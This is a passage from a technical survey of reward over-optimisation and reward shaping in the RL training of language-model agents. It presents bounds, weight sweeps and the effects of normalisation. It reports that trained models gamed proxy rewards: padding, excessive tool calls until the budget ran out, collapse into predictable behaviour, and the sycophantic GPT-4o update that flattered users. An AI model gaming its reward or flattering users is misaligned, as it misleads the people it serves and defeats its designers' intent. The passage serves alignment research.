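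Part of the lost gain is ordinary noise. If the score equals the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, then selecting on the score also selects on the noise. The share of any rise in score that is real is

variance of the true reward / (variance of the true reward + variance of the noise)

If the noise and the true reward have equal variances, half of the rise in the score is a rise in true reward. Noise of this kind makes the gain smaller than predicted but can't make the true reward fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers outside the reward model's training data. For example, a reward model trained only on cases in which longer answers were better will keep rewarding length even when it no longer helps. They did not expect their models to be capable of deliberately manipulating the reward model, and warn that the law may not hold for systems that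 are.

A common precaution is to subtract from the reward a penalty proportional to the KL divergence. In these experiments, policies trained with the penalty had higher proxy scores at a given divergence than those trained without it, but no better gold scores. The penalty made the policy settle at a smaller divergence, but stopping training early would have done the same. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

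A KL limit also can't be carried over from one method to another. Best-of-n selection peaked and declined at a smaller divergence than reinforcement learning, and it followed a different curve, d(α − βd). Some changes, such as a new phrase with no effect on quality, increase the divergence without changing either score, while a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a great deal. Policy size mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but both peaked at almost the same divergence.

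Rafailov and colleagues found the same rise and fall when they trained models without a separate reward model, and the formula for reinforcement learning fitted their results well. With looser limits on the divergence, their models did best after training on only a quarter of the data.

### How much movement the data can support

The 2022 law does not say how the safe distance depends on the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive a limit that does. In their model, each possible answer has an independent, normally distributed reward with standard deviation σ, and each answer is suitable for a given prompt with probability p. A policy that has seen M comparisons and moved by at most K nats can gain no more than

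σ√(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

The two terms have similar proofs. The starting policy chooses without knowing the rewards. For any positive number t, a standard inequality between averages under two policies then limits the gain to

K/t + tσ²/2

This is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). For the data term, M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM suit a given prompt. The data contain no evidence favouring any other answer, so the policy can do no better than choose the best of these. The same calculation, with ln(1 + 2pM) in place of K, gives the second limit.

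With M = 300,000 comparisons and p = 1, the data term is ln 600,001, or 13.3 nats, and the gain is at most 5.2σ. With 600 comparisons, the data term is 7.1 nats and the limit is 3.8σ, so 500 times as much data raises the limit by only 37%. Setting p = 1 assumes that every comparison is relevant to every prompt. If only 1% are relevant, the data term for 300,000 comparisons falls to 8.7 nats.

Moving the policy beyond that point can't raise the limit. The formula describes the best possible use of the data. A policy trained on a flawed predictor can do much worse, so the formula doesn't predict the fall in the Gao curve. Aouad and colleagues also construct a case in which, for large budgets, the gain comes within a factor of about √2 of the limit. They advise letting the KL budget grow with ln(pM).

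They tested the effect of the amount of training data using a gold model of 70 billion parameters and reward models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. The training data came from 1,000 prompts with 300 pairs of answers each, and the number of pairs used, M, ranged from 600 to 300,000. For each reward model, they found the value of n at which best-of-n selection gave the highest gold score on 128 new prompts. For the smallest reward models, a curve of the form a + b√(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. The √(ln M) curve also fitted well when random noise changed a third of the labels.

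These results support slow, roughly logarithmic growth, but they don't confirm the exact law. For the 0.6-billion-parameter models, ln M fitted almost as well as √(ln M), at 99.0%, and slightly better when the labels were noisy. √(ln M) fitted the larger models better. The experiments stopped at n = 8,192, about 8.0 nats, so they didn't test a budget near 13.3. With p = 1, the formula's data term would have been the smaller term only below about 1,500 comparisons, yet the peaks kept rising past that point. For the data term to explain this growth up to 300,000 comparisons, p would have to be below about 0.005. Aouad and colleagues did not train policies by reinforcement learning and leave that test to future work.

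### A guarantee from correlation

The limits so far concern how much a policy can gain. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, instead derive a minimum gain from how well the score tracks the true reward on the starting policy's behaviour. Let r be the correlation between the two over the situations and actions that the starting policy visits. With both gains in standard deviations under that policy, the bound is

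true gain ≥ (score gain − √((1 − r²)χ²)) / r

Here χ² is another measure of how far the policy has moved:

χ² = average of (μ(s, a) / μ₀(s, a) − 1) over what the trained policy visits

where μ and μ₀ are the trained and starting policies' occupancy measures, rescaled to sum to 1.

The proof splits the standardised score into r times the standardised true reward and a remainder. Under the starting policy, the remainder has mean zero and variance 1 − r². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, changing the policy can raise this mean by at most √((1 − r²)χ²). The score gain is therefore at most this amount plus r times the true gain, and rearranging gives the bound.

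If r = 0.8, then √(1 − r²) = 0.6. Suppose the scores follow a bell curve and the new policy keeps only the highest-scoring fraction f of the old behaviour. Then χ² = 1/f − 1 and the KL divergence is ln(1/f).

| Share kept | KL (nats) | χ² | Score gain | Guaranteed true gain | True gain if both follow a joint bell curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.80 | +0.25 | 0.64 |
| 1/10 | 2.3 | 9 | 1.75 | −0.06 | 1.40 |
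| 1/100 | 4.6 | 99 | 2.67 | −4.13 | 2.13 |

With a correlation of 0.8, the bound no longer guarantees an improvement by the time the policy keeps only a tenth of its old behaviour. The last column shows that the true reward may still be rising at that point, but the bound has to allow for the worst case, in which the predictor's errors are concentrated in the behaviour the policy keeps. At 7.4 nats, where the illustrative Gao curve peaks, the score would have to rise by at least 24 standard deviations for the bound to guarantee any improvement.

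Laidlaw and colleagues also used the bound to design a penalty on √χ² between occupancy measures. A second neural network estimates the divergence by learning to tell the two policies' behaviour apart. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs. The units differ between tasks, but higher is always better.

| Task | Starting policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on situations and actions |
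|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic response | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Chatbot training | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Tomato-watering grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

For a chatbot that answers once, penalising actions is the same as penalising occupancy, so the last two columns differ only in the kind of divergence. Every figure with a penalty uses the penalty strength that gave the best true reward, so the table shows what each penalty can achieve with good tuning. The chatbot result is compatible with the finding of Gao and colleagues, because a KL penalty can stop a policy before it collapses even if it gives no better trade-off at any given divergence.

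### What changes on long tasks

The Gao and Aouad experiments used single answers to prompts, so their KL budgets can't simply be applied to an agent that takes dozens of steps. Over a whole attempt, the KL divergence is the sum of the divergences at each step. Suppose the starting policy chooses a certain action with probability 0.8 at each of 30 steps, and the trained policy always chooses it. Each step contributes only 0.22 nats, but the total is 6.7 nats. The χ² divergence over the whole attempt is about 807, so the correlation bound with r = 0.8 requires a score gain of more than 17 standard deviations.

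The average difference per step between two policies' action probabilities can look harmless even when the total is large, and small changes in action can lead to very different situations. In the insulin task, the predictor's reward overweighted the cost of insulin. A policy that usually gave only slightly less insulin than the starting policy let blood glucose move far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that no penalty on the average difference between action probabilities can guarantee an improvement in every task, whatever its weight.

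The assumption that rewards are normally distributed also fails when a task is pass or fail. If a policy succeeds 5% of the time, its reward has a standard deviation of 0.22. In a predictable environment, moving the policy by ln 20, or 3.0 nats, can be enough to raise its success rate from 5% to 100%, a gain of 0.95. The Aouad formula would limit the gain to 0.53. The formula's other main assumption, that the rewards of different answers are independent, also suits agents poorly because their attempts often share most of their steps.

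The correlation bound compares the score with the true reward at each step, which is a problem on pass-or-fail tasks. The true reward on these tasks is zero until the end, so a good estimate of eventual success may have almost no correlation with it at most steps. Comparing whole attempts avoids this, but brings back the very large χ². The bound also doesn't apply if the trained policy does anything the starting policy never did, so it doesn't cover an agent that discovers a new way to heat the mug, even if the new way is better.

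### Whether a fixed score can ever be safe

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, argue that a sufficiently capable agent will cause a catastrophe under almost any fixed score that judges only outcomes. An outcome in their model can be a whole trajectory. They define a catastrophe as a result below a threshold v, which is at most what an uninformed policy, such as an untrained network, would achieve. To stay above v on average, a score must carry at least this many bits of information about what the designer wants:

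(1/q) × [v log₂(v/b) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v)/(1 − b))]

Here b is a baseline slightly above the average result of perfectly optimising a score unrelated to the designer's wishes. The number q is the highest probability, averaged over possible environments, with which a capable agent could bring about any one chosen outcome. A small q raises the requirement because the score has to identify many acceptable outcomes in case the agent cannot reach most of them.

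The result depends heavily on these numbers. With v = 0.5, b = 0.01 and q = one in a million, the requirement is 2.3 million bits, or about 290 kilobytes, which is no obstacle in practice. But for an agent that maintains a company's software, Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing one outcome might take terabytes and that a safe score might need to cover millions or billions of outcomes.

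The theorem also assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one cold mug is a failure gives no information about the next. A second version allows perfect generalisation within groups of similar outcomes but none between groups. A learned predictor is useful mainly because it generalises more widely, and Marklund and colleagues leave other forms of generalisation to future work. Their result concerns an agent that knows its environment and finds the best policy under the score, which takes far more optimisation than a training run applies if it stops after a few nats.

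They show that limited optimisation can still help. If some of the best uninformed policies turn out better than others, then with any amount of information, however small, some combination of score and KL penalty strength does better than any uninformed policy. The proof establishes only that such a combination exists, so a designer has to measure the true reward as the policy moves to find the right strength for a particular predictor.

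## Choosing the weight of the predictor term

The weight λ limits only the predictor's part of the reward, while a KL penalty limits how far the whole reward can move the policy. If λ is too large, the agent can gain more reward from a high predictor score than from a better chance of finishing the task. If λ is too small, the score hardly affects training. A short proof shows that if the policy maximises the combined reward, the true reward lost to an inaccurate score is bounded.

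### A limit on the loss

Let J(π) be the average true reward that policy π earns in an attempt, and S(π) the average total of its teacher signal. Let π* be the policy with the highest J, and π_λ the policy with the highest J + λS. By definition, π_λ does at least as well as π* on the combined reward:

J(π_λ) + λS(π_λ) ≥ J(π*) + λS(π*)

Rearranging gives

J(π*) − J(π_λ) ≤ λ(S(π_λ) − S(π*)) ≤ λB

where B is the largest difference in S between any two policies.

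Suppose λ = 0.1 and an attempt takes 50 steps. If the agent receives the score at every step, its total lies between 0 and 50, so B is 50 and the limit on the loss is 5. That limit is useless when a success is worth 1, because no policy can lose more than 1. Progress differences add up to the final score minus the initial score, and the initial score is the same for every attempt at a task. B is then 1 and the limit is 0.1, so if the best policy succeeds 90% of the time, π_λ succeeds at least 80% of the time. With summed scores, the designer would need λ = 0.002 for the same limit. If the final score is counted as zero, B is 0 and the predictor term causes no loss, consistent with the shaping theorem.

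The middle expression in the proof shows that π_λ can get less true reward than π* only if the predictor gives π_λ a higher average score. A small λ therefore matters most when the designer doubts the predictor.

The proof also holds within a limited set of policies, such as those one model can represent. On a hard task, however, even the best policy in the set may earn little true reward. If it succeeds 8% of the time, a limit of 0.1 on the loss of true reward allows a policy that never succeeds.

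Pham, Vaze and Chin (2026), in *Optimistic Policy Regularization*, prove a similar limit for agents that play Atari games. Their bonus favours actions that were common in the agent's own best episodes. At each step it lies between −2βm and 2βm, where β is the weight and m is the average size of recent rewards. With a discount of γ per step, the total bonus lies within 2βm/(1 − γ) of zero, so the best policy under the combined reward loses at most

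4βm / (1 − γ)

If all the game's rewards are positive, the current policy's discounted return is roughly m/(1 − γ). With β = 0.1, the possible loss is then about 40% of that return, so a weight that looks small for one step can be large over a whole attempt.

### Policies that have not reached the optimum

The proof does not cover a policy that is still in training or is stuck. If the policy's combined reward is ε below the best possible, the same steps give a limit of λB + ε, and ε can be large. With λ = 0.25 and the final score as the teacher signal, an agent that always puts the cold mug on the table earns 0.20, while one that always completes the task earns the maximum of 1.25. For the first agent ε is therefore 1.05, and the limit does not rule out a success rate of zero.

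A smaller weight can still help such an agent, because it makes the wrong behaviour less attractive while the agent is weak. If trying to heat the mug succeeds with probability p, and the flawed predictor's scores are as before (0.3 for a cold mug in hand, 0.8 for one on the table), trying to heat it has the higher average reward when

p(1 + λ) + (1 − p) × 0.3λ > 0.8λ

which simplifies to

p > 0.5λ / (1 + 0.7λ)

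This gives a threshold of 11% at λ = 0.25 (the original example), 4.7% at λ = 0.1 and 2.4% at λ = 0.05. An agent that succeeds 5% of the time would move towards the cold mug at λ = 0.25 and away from it at the two lower weights, if it sampled enough attempts to measure these averages.

### An exact score with a fixed weight

Hu and colleagues use λ = 0.25 in TEV. Their reward is a useful test of the weight because their score is exact. For each task, a program generates a complete and correct hidden state, such as the records of a retail company. It then turns the records into files and damages them in known ways, for example by duplicating or deleting rows. The agent has to repair the data and build the required outputs. After every turn, a separate program compares the agent's files with the correct state at each stage of the work.

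The score is a weighted sum over the stages, with weights that add to 1. A stage gets no more credit than the weakest stage it depends on. Suppose the agent loads the tables correctly (weight 0.3), gets half of the joined records right (weight 0.4) and computes totals that look correct (weight 0.3). The totals depend on the joined records, so they get half credit, and the score is 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.15 = 0.65. Before accepting a task, Hu and colleagues also check that 14 ways of gaming the score all earn zero.

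Keeping the final score in the reward deliberately changes the objective so that groups in which every attempt fails still give a training signal. To see how much this helps, Hu and colleagues graded 192 attempts at versions of one data-warehouse task, half made by an untrained 27-billion-parameter model and half by a trained one. No attempt passed, so a pass-or-fail reward would have given no signal in any of the 24 groups, but the progress scores differed within every group.

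A passing attempt always has a score of 1 and earns 1.25. A failing attempt earns at most 0.25, which happens when the agent completes all the work but never submits it, so every pass earns more than any failure. This ranking depends on leaving later rewards undiscounted, as Hu and colleagues do. With a discount of 0.95 per step, a success 50 steps away is worth 0.08 at the start, less than an immediate progress reward of 0.25.

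### How the less reliable policy can win

Training compares average rewards, and a policy's average also includes its failures. If a policy passes with probability p and its failures have an average final score of f, its average reward is

p(1 + λ) + (1 − p)λf

Suppose policy A passes 40% of the time and its failures score 0.9 on average, while policy B passes 45% of the time and its failures score 0.3.

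| λ | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.447 | 0.481 |
| 0.154 | 0.545 | 0.545 |
| 0.25 | 0.635 | 0.604 |

At λ = 0.25, the reward favours A even though A passes less often. The two policies tie when λ equals the difference in pass rate divided by the difference in average score. Including successes, A's average score is 0.94 and B's is 0.615, so they tie at λ = 0.05/0.325, or about 0.154.

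The reversal has a limit. The less reliable policy gains most when all its failures score 1 and all the other policy's failures score 0. Even then, it wins only if the gap in pass rates is less than

λ(1 − p₁) / (1 + λ)

where p₁ is its own pass rate. At λ = 0.25 this is never more than 0.2, and for policy A it is 0.12. Hu and colleagues' limit is tighter than λB, which would be 0.25, because a pass in their system always receives the full score. A learned predictor may give a successful attempt less than 1, and then only the looser limit applies.

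A designer can estimate the tie point from two saved versions of a policy, but the measurement takes many attempts. For a gap between 40% and 45% to be twice its standard error, each policy needs about 780 attempts.

### TEV's results

Hu and colleagues trained models of three sizes and measured how often each fully solved tasks. ALE-CM is the computing and mathematics part of Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional tasks, and Terminal-Bench consists of command-line tasks. The researchers used only the tasks related to computing and mathematics from Terminal-Bench 3.0 and 4.0.

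| Model size (parameters) | Test | Before training, % | After training, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 billion | ALE-CM | 6 | 7 |
| 9 billion | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 17.8 | 22.7 |
| 27 billion | ALE-CM | 12 | 16 |
| 27 billion | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 76.4 | 79.4 |
| 27 billion | Terminal-Bench 3.0 | 9 | 14 |
| 27 billion | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 4 | 10 |
| 320 billion | Terminal-Bench 3.0 | 20 | 27 |
| 320 billion | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 29 | 37 |

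The 27-billion-parameter model solved five ALE-CM tasks (28%) at least once in five attempts, up from three (17%).

These gains come from the new training tasks as well as the reward, and only the 9-billion-parameter experiments separate the two effects. On the same training tasks, pass-or-fail reward left the model's success rate on ALE-CM at 6%, and adding the progress reward gave 7%. With 18 tasks and five attempts at each, that is a difference of about one attempt in 90. This is weak evidence that the reward itself raises full success, although the average partial score improved more clearly.

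Hu and colleagues used λ = 0.25 in every run and never tuned it. They argue that any harm from the changed objective would show up in their results, which count only full passes. The comparison with pass-or-fail reward rules out a large loss at this weight for the smallest model, but it doesn't show whether 0.1 or 0.5 would have worked better, or whether 0.25 is safe for a learned predictor that makes mistakes.

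### Comparing weights between experiments

Other experiments have used similar weights. The JEV experiments and Ma and colleagues' work on AppWorld both used λ = 0.5. In Gao, Xu and colleagues' mathematics experiments, the ratio of the two weights corresponded to λ = 0.2.

These weights are hard to compare because they multiply different quantities. A weight's effect depends on how much the weighted signal can differ between two attempts, relative to the reward for success. In the mathematics experiments, the same weight limited the predictor term to a fifth of the success reward under the Delta rule, but let the agent earn many times that reward by padding when the raw step scores were summed.

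*TimeRewarder* (2025) adds a success reward to learned progress differences and adjusts the weight on success to match the scale of the two terms, so that neither dominates just because its numbers are larger. Matching the scales makes weights easier to compare, but it doesn't help decide how far to trust the predictor.

### When the term is too small

A very small λ limits the damage from a bad predictor, but it can also leave the agent with almost nothing to learn from when every attempt in a group fails. If training subtracts the group's mean reward but does not divide by its standard deviation, the successful attempt in a group of eight with one success has an advantage of 0.875. In an all-fail group, an attempt with a predictor score 0.2 above the group average has an advantage of 0.05 at λ = 0.25 and 0.002 at λ = 0.01. At the smaller weight, the all-fail groups have almost no influence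 on training, although they are the main reason for adding the predictor. Dividing by the standard deviation removes much of λ's effect on the advantages.

Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, tested both risks in one sweep. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model to persuade a simulated person to accept a proposal, such as a medical or financial plan. A larger frozen model with a hidden personality played the person. After each reply, their system asks the frozen model three yes-or-no questions, including whether it has become more open to the proposal. The belief is the average probability of "yes" minus that of "no", so it lies between −1 and 1, and the teacher signal is half the change in belief.

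The true reward is 3 for full acceptance, 1 for conditional acceptance, −1 for no decision and −3 for rejection. A judge model's rating of the conversation can add or subtract up to 2. The table gives the percentage of 120 test conversations that ended in full acceptance.

| λ | After 60 training steps | Best saved version |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.7 | 35.8 |
| 0.5 | 52.5 | 52.5 |
| 1 | 25.0 | 30.0 |

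With λ = 0, more and more groups of four conversations had identical outcomes and gave no signal. Adding the belief term restored a signal to most of them. With λ = 1, the best saved version raised the simulated person's belief to an average of +0.67, matching the λ = 0.5 model, but obtained full acceptance much less often. The belief signal is poor at distinguishing full from conditional acceptance. Given one conversation of each kind, it ranks the full acceptance higher only 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

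The λB limit does not cover this case. The final belief can change the teacher signal by at most 1, while full acceptance earns 2 more than conditional acceptance, so full acceptance has the higher total even at λ = 1, leaving the judge's rating aside. The model still ended up with less than full acceptance, probably because raising the belief was easier to learn than getting full acceptance. Liu and colleagues also divide the outcome part of the update by its standard deviation but not the belief part, which can give the belief term more weight than it has in these totals.

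They trained each setting only once, and the λ = 0 run alone varied by 14 points between saved versions. The sweep is good evidence that the weight matters here, but it doesn't show which value is best. They also warn that the training reward can't be used to choose λ.

### Other sweeps

*Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL* (2026) varies the weight on a success signal from a vision-language model while keeping the exploration reward fixed. With a weight of 1, the exploration reward can dominate, and the robot does poorly at learning to open a tap and takes longer to learn to slide a plate. A weight of 10 works well on both tasks, while a weight of 50 works for the tap but makes training unstable for the plate. A large weight also increases the effect of the vision-language model's mistakes.

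Some methods are much less sensitive to the weight. *VLM-AR3L* (2026), which also uses vision-language models to reward agents, reports good results over a broad range of weights and a decline only at extreme values. In *OpenReward* (2025), a model that judges long answers receives an extra reward for using tools well. Raising the weight of this extra reward from 0.5 to 1 made no statistically significant difference.

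The condition for receiving the extra reward mattered more in that case. *OpenReward* normally gives it only when the judgement is correct. When the model could also receive it for a wrong judgement, it began to search far more than it needed to. When the reward was removed entirely, the model often skipped the tools and guessed. But a bonus given only for correct results can't help when every attempt in a group fails.

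### Lowering the weight during training

A designer can also use the predictor while the agent is weak and then reduce λ to zero. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (Zhao, Cao and Hu, 2026) compared this with a fixed weight. The researchers trained a 9-billion-parameter model to edit film trailers using software tools. One language model scored every turn. The researchers normalised each score against other attempts at the same turn and weighted it by λ = 0.5 in the update. A different model scored the outcome where judgement was needed.

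λ stayed at 0.5 for all 50 updates in one run and fell to zero between updates 20 and 30 in another. The table shows results on films that were not in the training data. In shot selection, the agent chooses which shots to use, and in the final edit it adds sound and transitions.

| Training | Overall score | Shot selection | Final edit | Attempts cut off, % | Tool calls per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
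| None | 0.284 | 0.657 | 0.152 | 1.5 | 61.4 |
| Outcome reward only | 0.413 | 0.821 | 0.201 | 0.3 | 52.2 |
| Fixed λ | 0.334 | 0.482 | 0.239 | 44.1 | 165.8 |
| λ reduced to zero | 0.447 | 0.804 | 0.293 | 6.2 | 99.5 |

With the fixed weight, the turn scores kept rising after update 30 while the outcome score fell. The agent kept inspecting footage and calling tools until it ran out of budget, often without delivering a result. Its shot-selection score was about 0.478, the score an agent would get by selecting every available shot. Each inspection could look sensible to a judge scoring single turns, even though together they used up the budget the agent needed to finish.

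Reducing the weight avoided most of this and kept some of the early benefit. Nearly all the gain over outcome reward alone came from the final edit, the longest kind of task, and the two methods were close on the other tasks. Zhao and colleagues chose when to reduce λ after seeing where the fixed-weight run went wrong, so a team with a new task would not know in advance when to reduce it. They also appear to have trained each version only once, although they evaluated it four times.

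In *Adaptive Milestone Reward for GUI Agents*, Zheng, Mo and colleagues (2026) train agents to operate Android phones and lower the weight by a constant factor after each training epoch. A language model reads successful attempts and lists their milestones, such as clicking the search button, and later attempts earn a reward for matching them. A 7-billion-parameter agent completed 44.0% of the test tasks with this reward, against 39.7% with outcome reward alone. That difference reflects both the milestones and the falling weight.

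Reducing λ too soon can also do harm. *From Sufficiency to Reflection* (2025) compares several schedules for a model that answers questions using retrieved documents. A linear reduction did worst, lowering accuracy by an average of 2.35 points, which the paper attributes to the extra signal fading too early. *Think Outside the Policy* (2025), however, uses a linear schedule to reduce the weight of a bonus from 1 to zero by the end of training, but gives the bonus only for correct answers.

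If the predictor is still learning while the agent trains, its early scores may be the least reliable. *From Connectivity to Rewards* (2026) therefore keeps λ at 0 until the agent has explored enough to train the predictor, then raises it gradually to 1 and later lowers it to 0 again. It returns λ to 0 because the predictor's reward is not potential-based and changes which policy is best.

Once λ reaches zero, the training objective is the true reward again, but as Pham and colleagues point out, reducing a bonus does not undo the updates it has already caused. An agent that has learned to put every mug down cold will fail every attempt in every group, so the true reward alone gives it no signal to change.

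With groups of eight trajectories, the share of groups in which every trajectory fails drops to about 10% once the agent succeeds a quarter of the time, so the predictor is then needed much less. This is a reason to tie the reduction in its weight to the agent's success rate instead of a fixed number of updates. According to Bahrpeyma, how fast the reward can change without destabilising the learner is still an open question.

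### The GPT-4o sycophancy update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished the release on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later.

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives OpenAI's explanation for a sycophantic update to GPT-4o. The company trains its models on several reward signals, and their relative weights shape the result. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers, along with changes to memory and fresher data. OpenAI believes that together these changes "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI's first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy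 in GPT-4o* (2025), said that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

Adding a new signal can change which answer scores higher, even if the old signal keeps its weight. Suppose a flattering answer scores 0.30 lower than a candid one on the primary reward and 0.50 higher on user ratings. The candid answer leads by 0.05 if the ratings have a weight of 0.5, but the flattering answer leads by 0.05 if that weight is 0.7. These numbers are invented, and OpenAI has not published the real weights.

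The usual checks did not stop the release. OpenAI had no evaluation that specifically tracked sycophancy, and its general tests looked good. Small user trials also looked good, but one measure in such trials is the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback that the update had added to training. A model that had learned to win approval would be expected to do well on that measure. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users in the trial liked it.

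OpenAI calls this an early assessment and does not separate the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes, each of which had looked beneficial when tested alone. The case also differs from that of an agent with a pass-or-fail task, because a chatbot's primary reward only approximates what its designers want. After the withdrawal, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when trials with users look good.

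## When normalisation cancels the weight

Lowering λ is meant to limit how much a wrong score can influence training. In standard GRPO it often doesn't, because dividing a group's rewards by their standard deviation can cancel λ. This happens in all-fail groups, where designers most want the teacher signal to have an effect.

### Four failed attempts

Suppose four attempts at the mug task all fail, with teacher signals of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. Their training rewards are λ times these numbers, with a mean of 0.5λ and a standard deviation of 0.224λ. The last attempt's advantage is therefore

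(0.8λ − 0.5λ) / 0.224λ = 1.34

and λ has disappeared. The last column of the table shows what happens if the first attempt succeeds and earns an extra 1.

| Teacher signal | All fail, λ = 0.1 | All fail, λ = 0.001 | First attempt succeeds, λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −1.34 | −1.34 | 1.73 |
| 0.4 | −0.45 | −0.45 | −0.63 |
| 0.6 | 0.45 | 0.45 | −0.58 |
| 0.8 | 1.34 | 1.34 | −0.53 |

One success in a group makes the standard deviation much larger, which shrinks the differences between the failures' advantages to almost nothing. In a group with no success, only the constant ε in GRPO's formula limits how far normalisation cancels the weight λ. If ε is one millionth, λ would have to fall to about 0.0000045 to halve the failures' advantages.

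The weight also cancels when every attempt succeeds. *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* (2026) derives this cancellation for groups in which every answer matches the majority, and notes that those answers can all be wrong. A policy with a 95% success rate produces all-success groups as often as one with a 5% success rate produces all-fail groups, so the problem can return late in training.

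This changes the cold-mug calculation. With λ = 0.05 and rewards compared directly, trying to heat the mug had a higher expected reward than putting it down cold once heating succeeded more than 2.4% of the time. Suppose instead that GRPO divides by the standard deviation in groups of eight, and that half of the attempts try to heat the mug and half put it down cold. As λ shrinks, the success rate above which the average update favours heating approaches about 26% instead of zero. If heating succeeds 5% of the time, about 82% of groups contain no success, and almost all of these groups reinforce putting the mug down cold, at full strength.

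The λB limit still holds for a policy that maximises the combined reward, but training with normalised rewards may not produce that policy. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) explains that dividing by each group's standard deviation reweights the tasks by a factor that depends on the sampled attempts. The average update therefore generally differs from the gradient of the original objective.

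Dividing by the standard deviation can also cancel an intended bonus. If a bonus multiplies the reward of every correct attempt in a group by the same factor, the standard deviation grows by that factor too. *Learning Spatiotemporal Sensitivity in Video LLMs via Counterfactual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that such a bonus adds almost nothing to the advantages.

### The dark room experiments

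Wang tested the consequences in a study of 74 preregistered training arms, recording predictions before the runs finished. The "dark room" in the study's title refers to an old puzzle about why an agent that tries to minimise surprise wouldn't stay in a dark room, where nothing unexpected happens.

In the main experiments, Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters did household tasks in ALFWorld, in groups of four attempts. A completed task earned 10, and each invalid command cost 0.1. At every step the agent also predicted its next observation, including its location and whether it would see any objects. A program gave the prediction a score Φ between 0 and 1, and the agent received

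0.1 × (Φₜ − Φₜ₋₁)

These rewards telescope, so over a whole attempt they can add or subtract at most 0.1, a hundredth of the reward for success. Yet training collapsed in all eleven ALFWorld and WebShop runs that kept this reward under GRPO's ordinary division. The 4-billion-parameter model's success rate reached 34.4% at training step 25, began to fall around step 45 and was zero by step 85. By the end, its predictions were almost perfectly accurate and its attempts ran to the 50-step limit.

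Wang replayed a collapsed 1.7-billion-parameter policy and a healthy one. The collapsed policy visited 1.25 locations per attempt, compared with 4.6 for the healthy one, and repeated its previous action 93% of the time, compared with 21%. But only 0.5% of its commands were invalid, compared with 17.3%, so a designer who checked only whether the agent followed the rules would have preferred the collapsed policy.

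*Proposition 1* in the study gives the conditions for cancellation. In an all-fail group, the reward of attempt i is

Rᵢ = C + λsᵢ − pᵢ

where C is the shared task reward, sᵢ the total change in the prediction score and pᵢ the total penalty for invalid commands. Let σₛ and σₚ be the standard deviations of s and p within the group. If λσₛ is much larger than both σₚ and ε, the advantage approaches

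(sᵢ − s̄) / σₛ

which does not contain λ. If the penalties vary much more than the weighted scores, the advantage depends only on the penalties and again does not contain λ. Changing λ matters when the two spreads are of similar size, or when both are close to ε.

The software that Wang used also pooled the rewards of individual steps instead of adding them up for each attempt. A group of four attempts supplied up to 200 values, and GRPO divided by their standard deviation. The changes in score cancel over an attempt, but they still vary from step to step, so the small limit on their total offered no protection. Pooling also allows larger advantages, because the largest possible value among n normalised rewards is (n − 1)/√n, which is 1.5 for four attempts and about 14 for 200 steps.

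Wang varied λ tenfold with the 4-billion-parameter model:

| λ | Size of advantages in all-fail groups | Success at the end of training, % |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | ±7.3 | 1.0 |
| 0.03 | ±9.1 | 0.0 |
| 0.1 | ±7.2 | 1.0 |

This fits the proposition but doesn't prove that the prediction scores dominated, because advantages driven by the penalties would not depend on λ either. Runs with the same penalty and no prediction reward did not collapse, which is stronger evidence.

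Once success starts to fall, the process reinforces itself, because fewer successes mean more all-fail groups, and these push the policy further towards predictable behaviour. In the two runs where Wang logged the share of all-fail groups, that share rose to 100% and stayed there.

### Removing the division

The next table shows how the final 4-billion-parameter policies did on 140 test games. The first row averages three training runs, and each of the other rows comes from a single run.

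| Training | Success, % |
|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO, no prediction reward | 44.1 |
| Ordinary GRPO with prediction reward | 0.7 |
| Prediction reward, all-fail groups dropped | 40.7 |
| Prediction reward, mean subtracted but no division | 52.9 |
| No prediction reward, mean subtracted but no division | 57.9 |

Removing the division was enough to prevent the collapse. The prediction reward still brought no measurable benefit, since the run without it did at least as well under the same normalisation.

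Results with other training methods point to the same cause. Training collapsed with GiGPO, which groups individual steps as well as whole attempts but still divides by a group's standard deviation. It did not collapse with PPO or RLOO, which do not divide within groups, or with REINFORCE++, which divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch. Wang ran each comparison once, so the results are better evidence about whether training collapses than about which method performs best.

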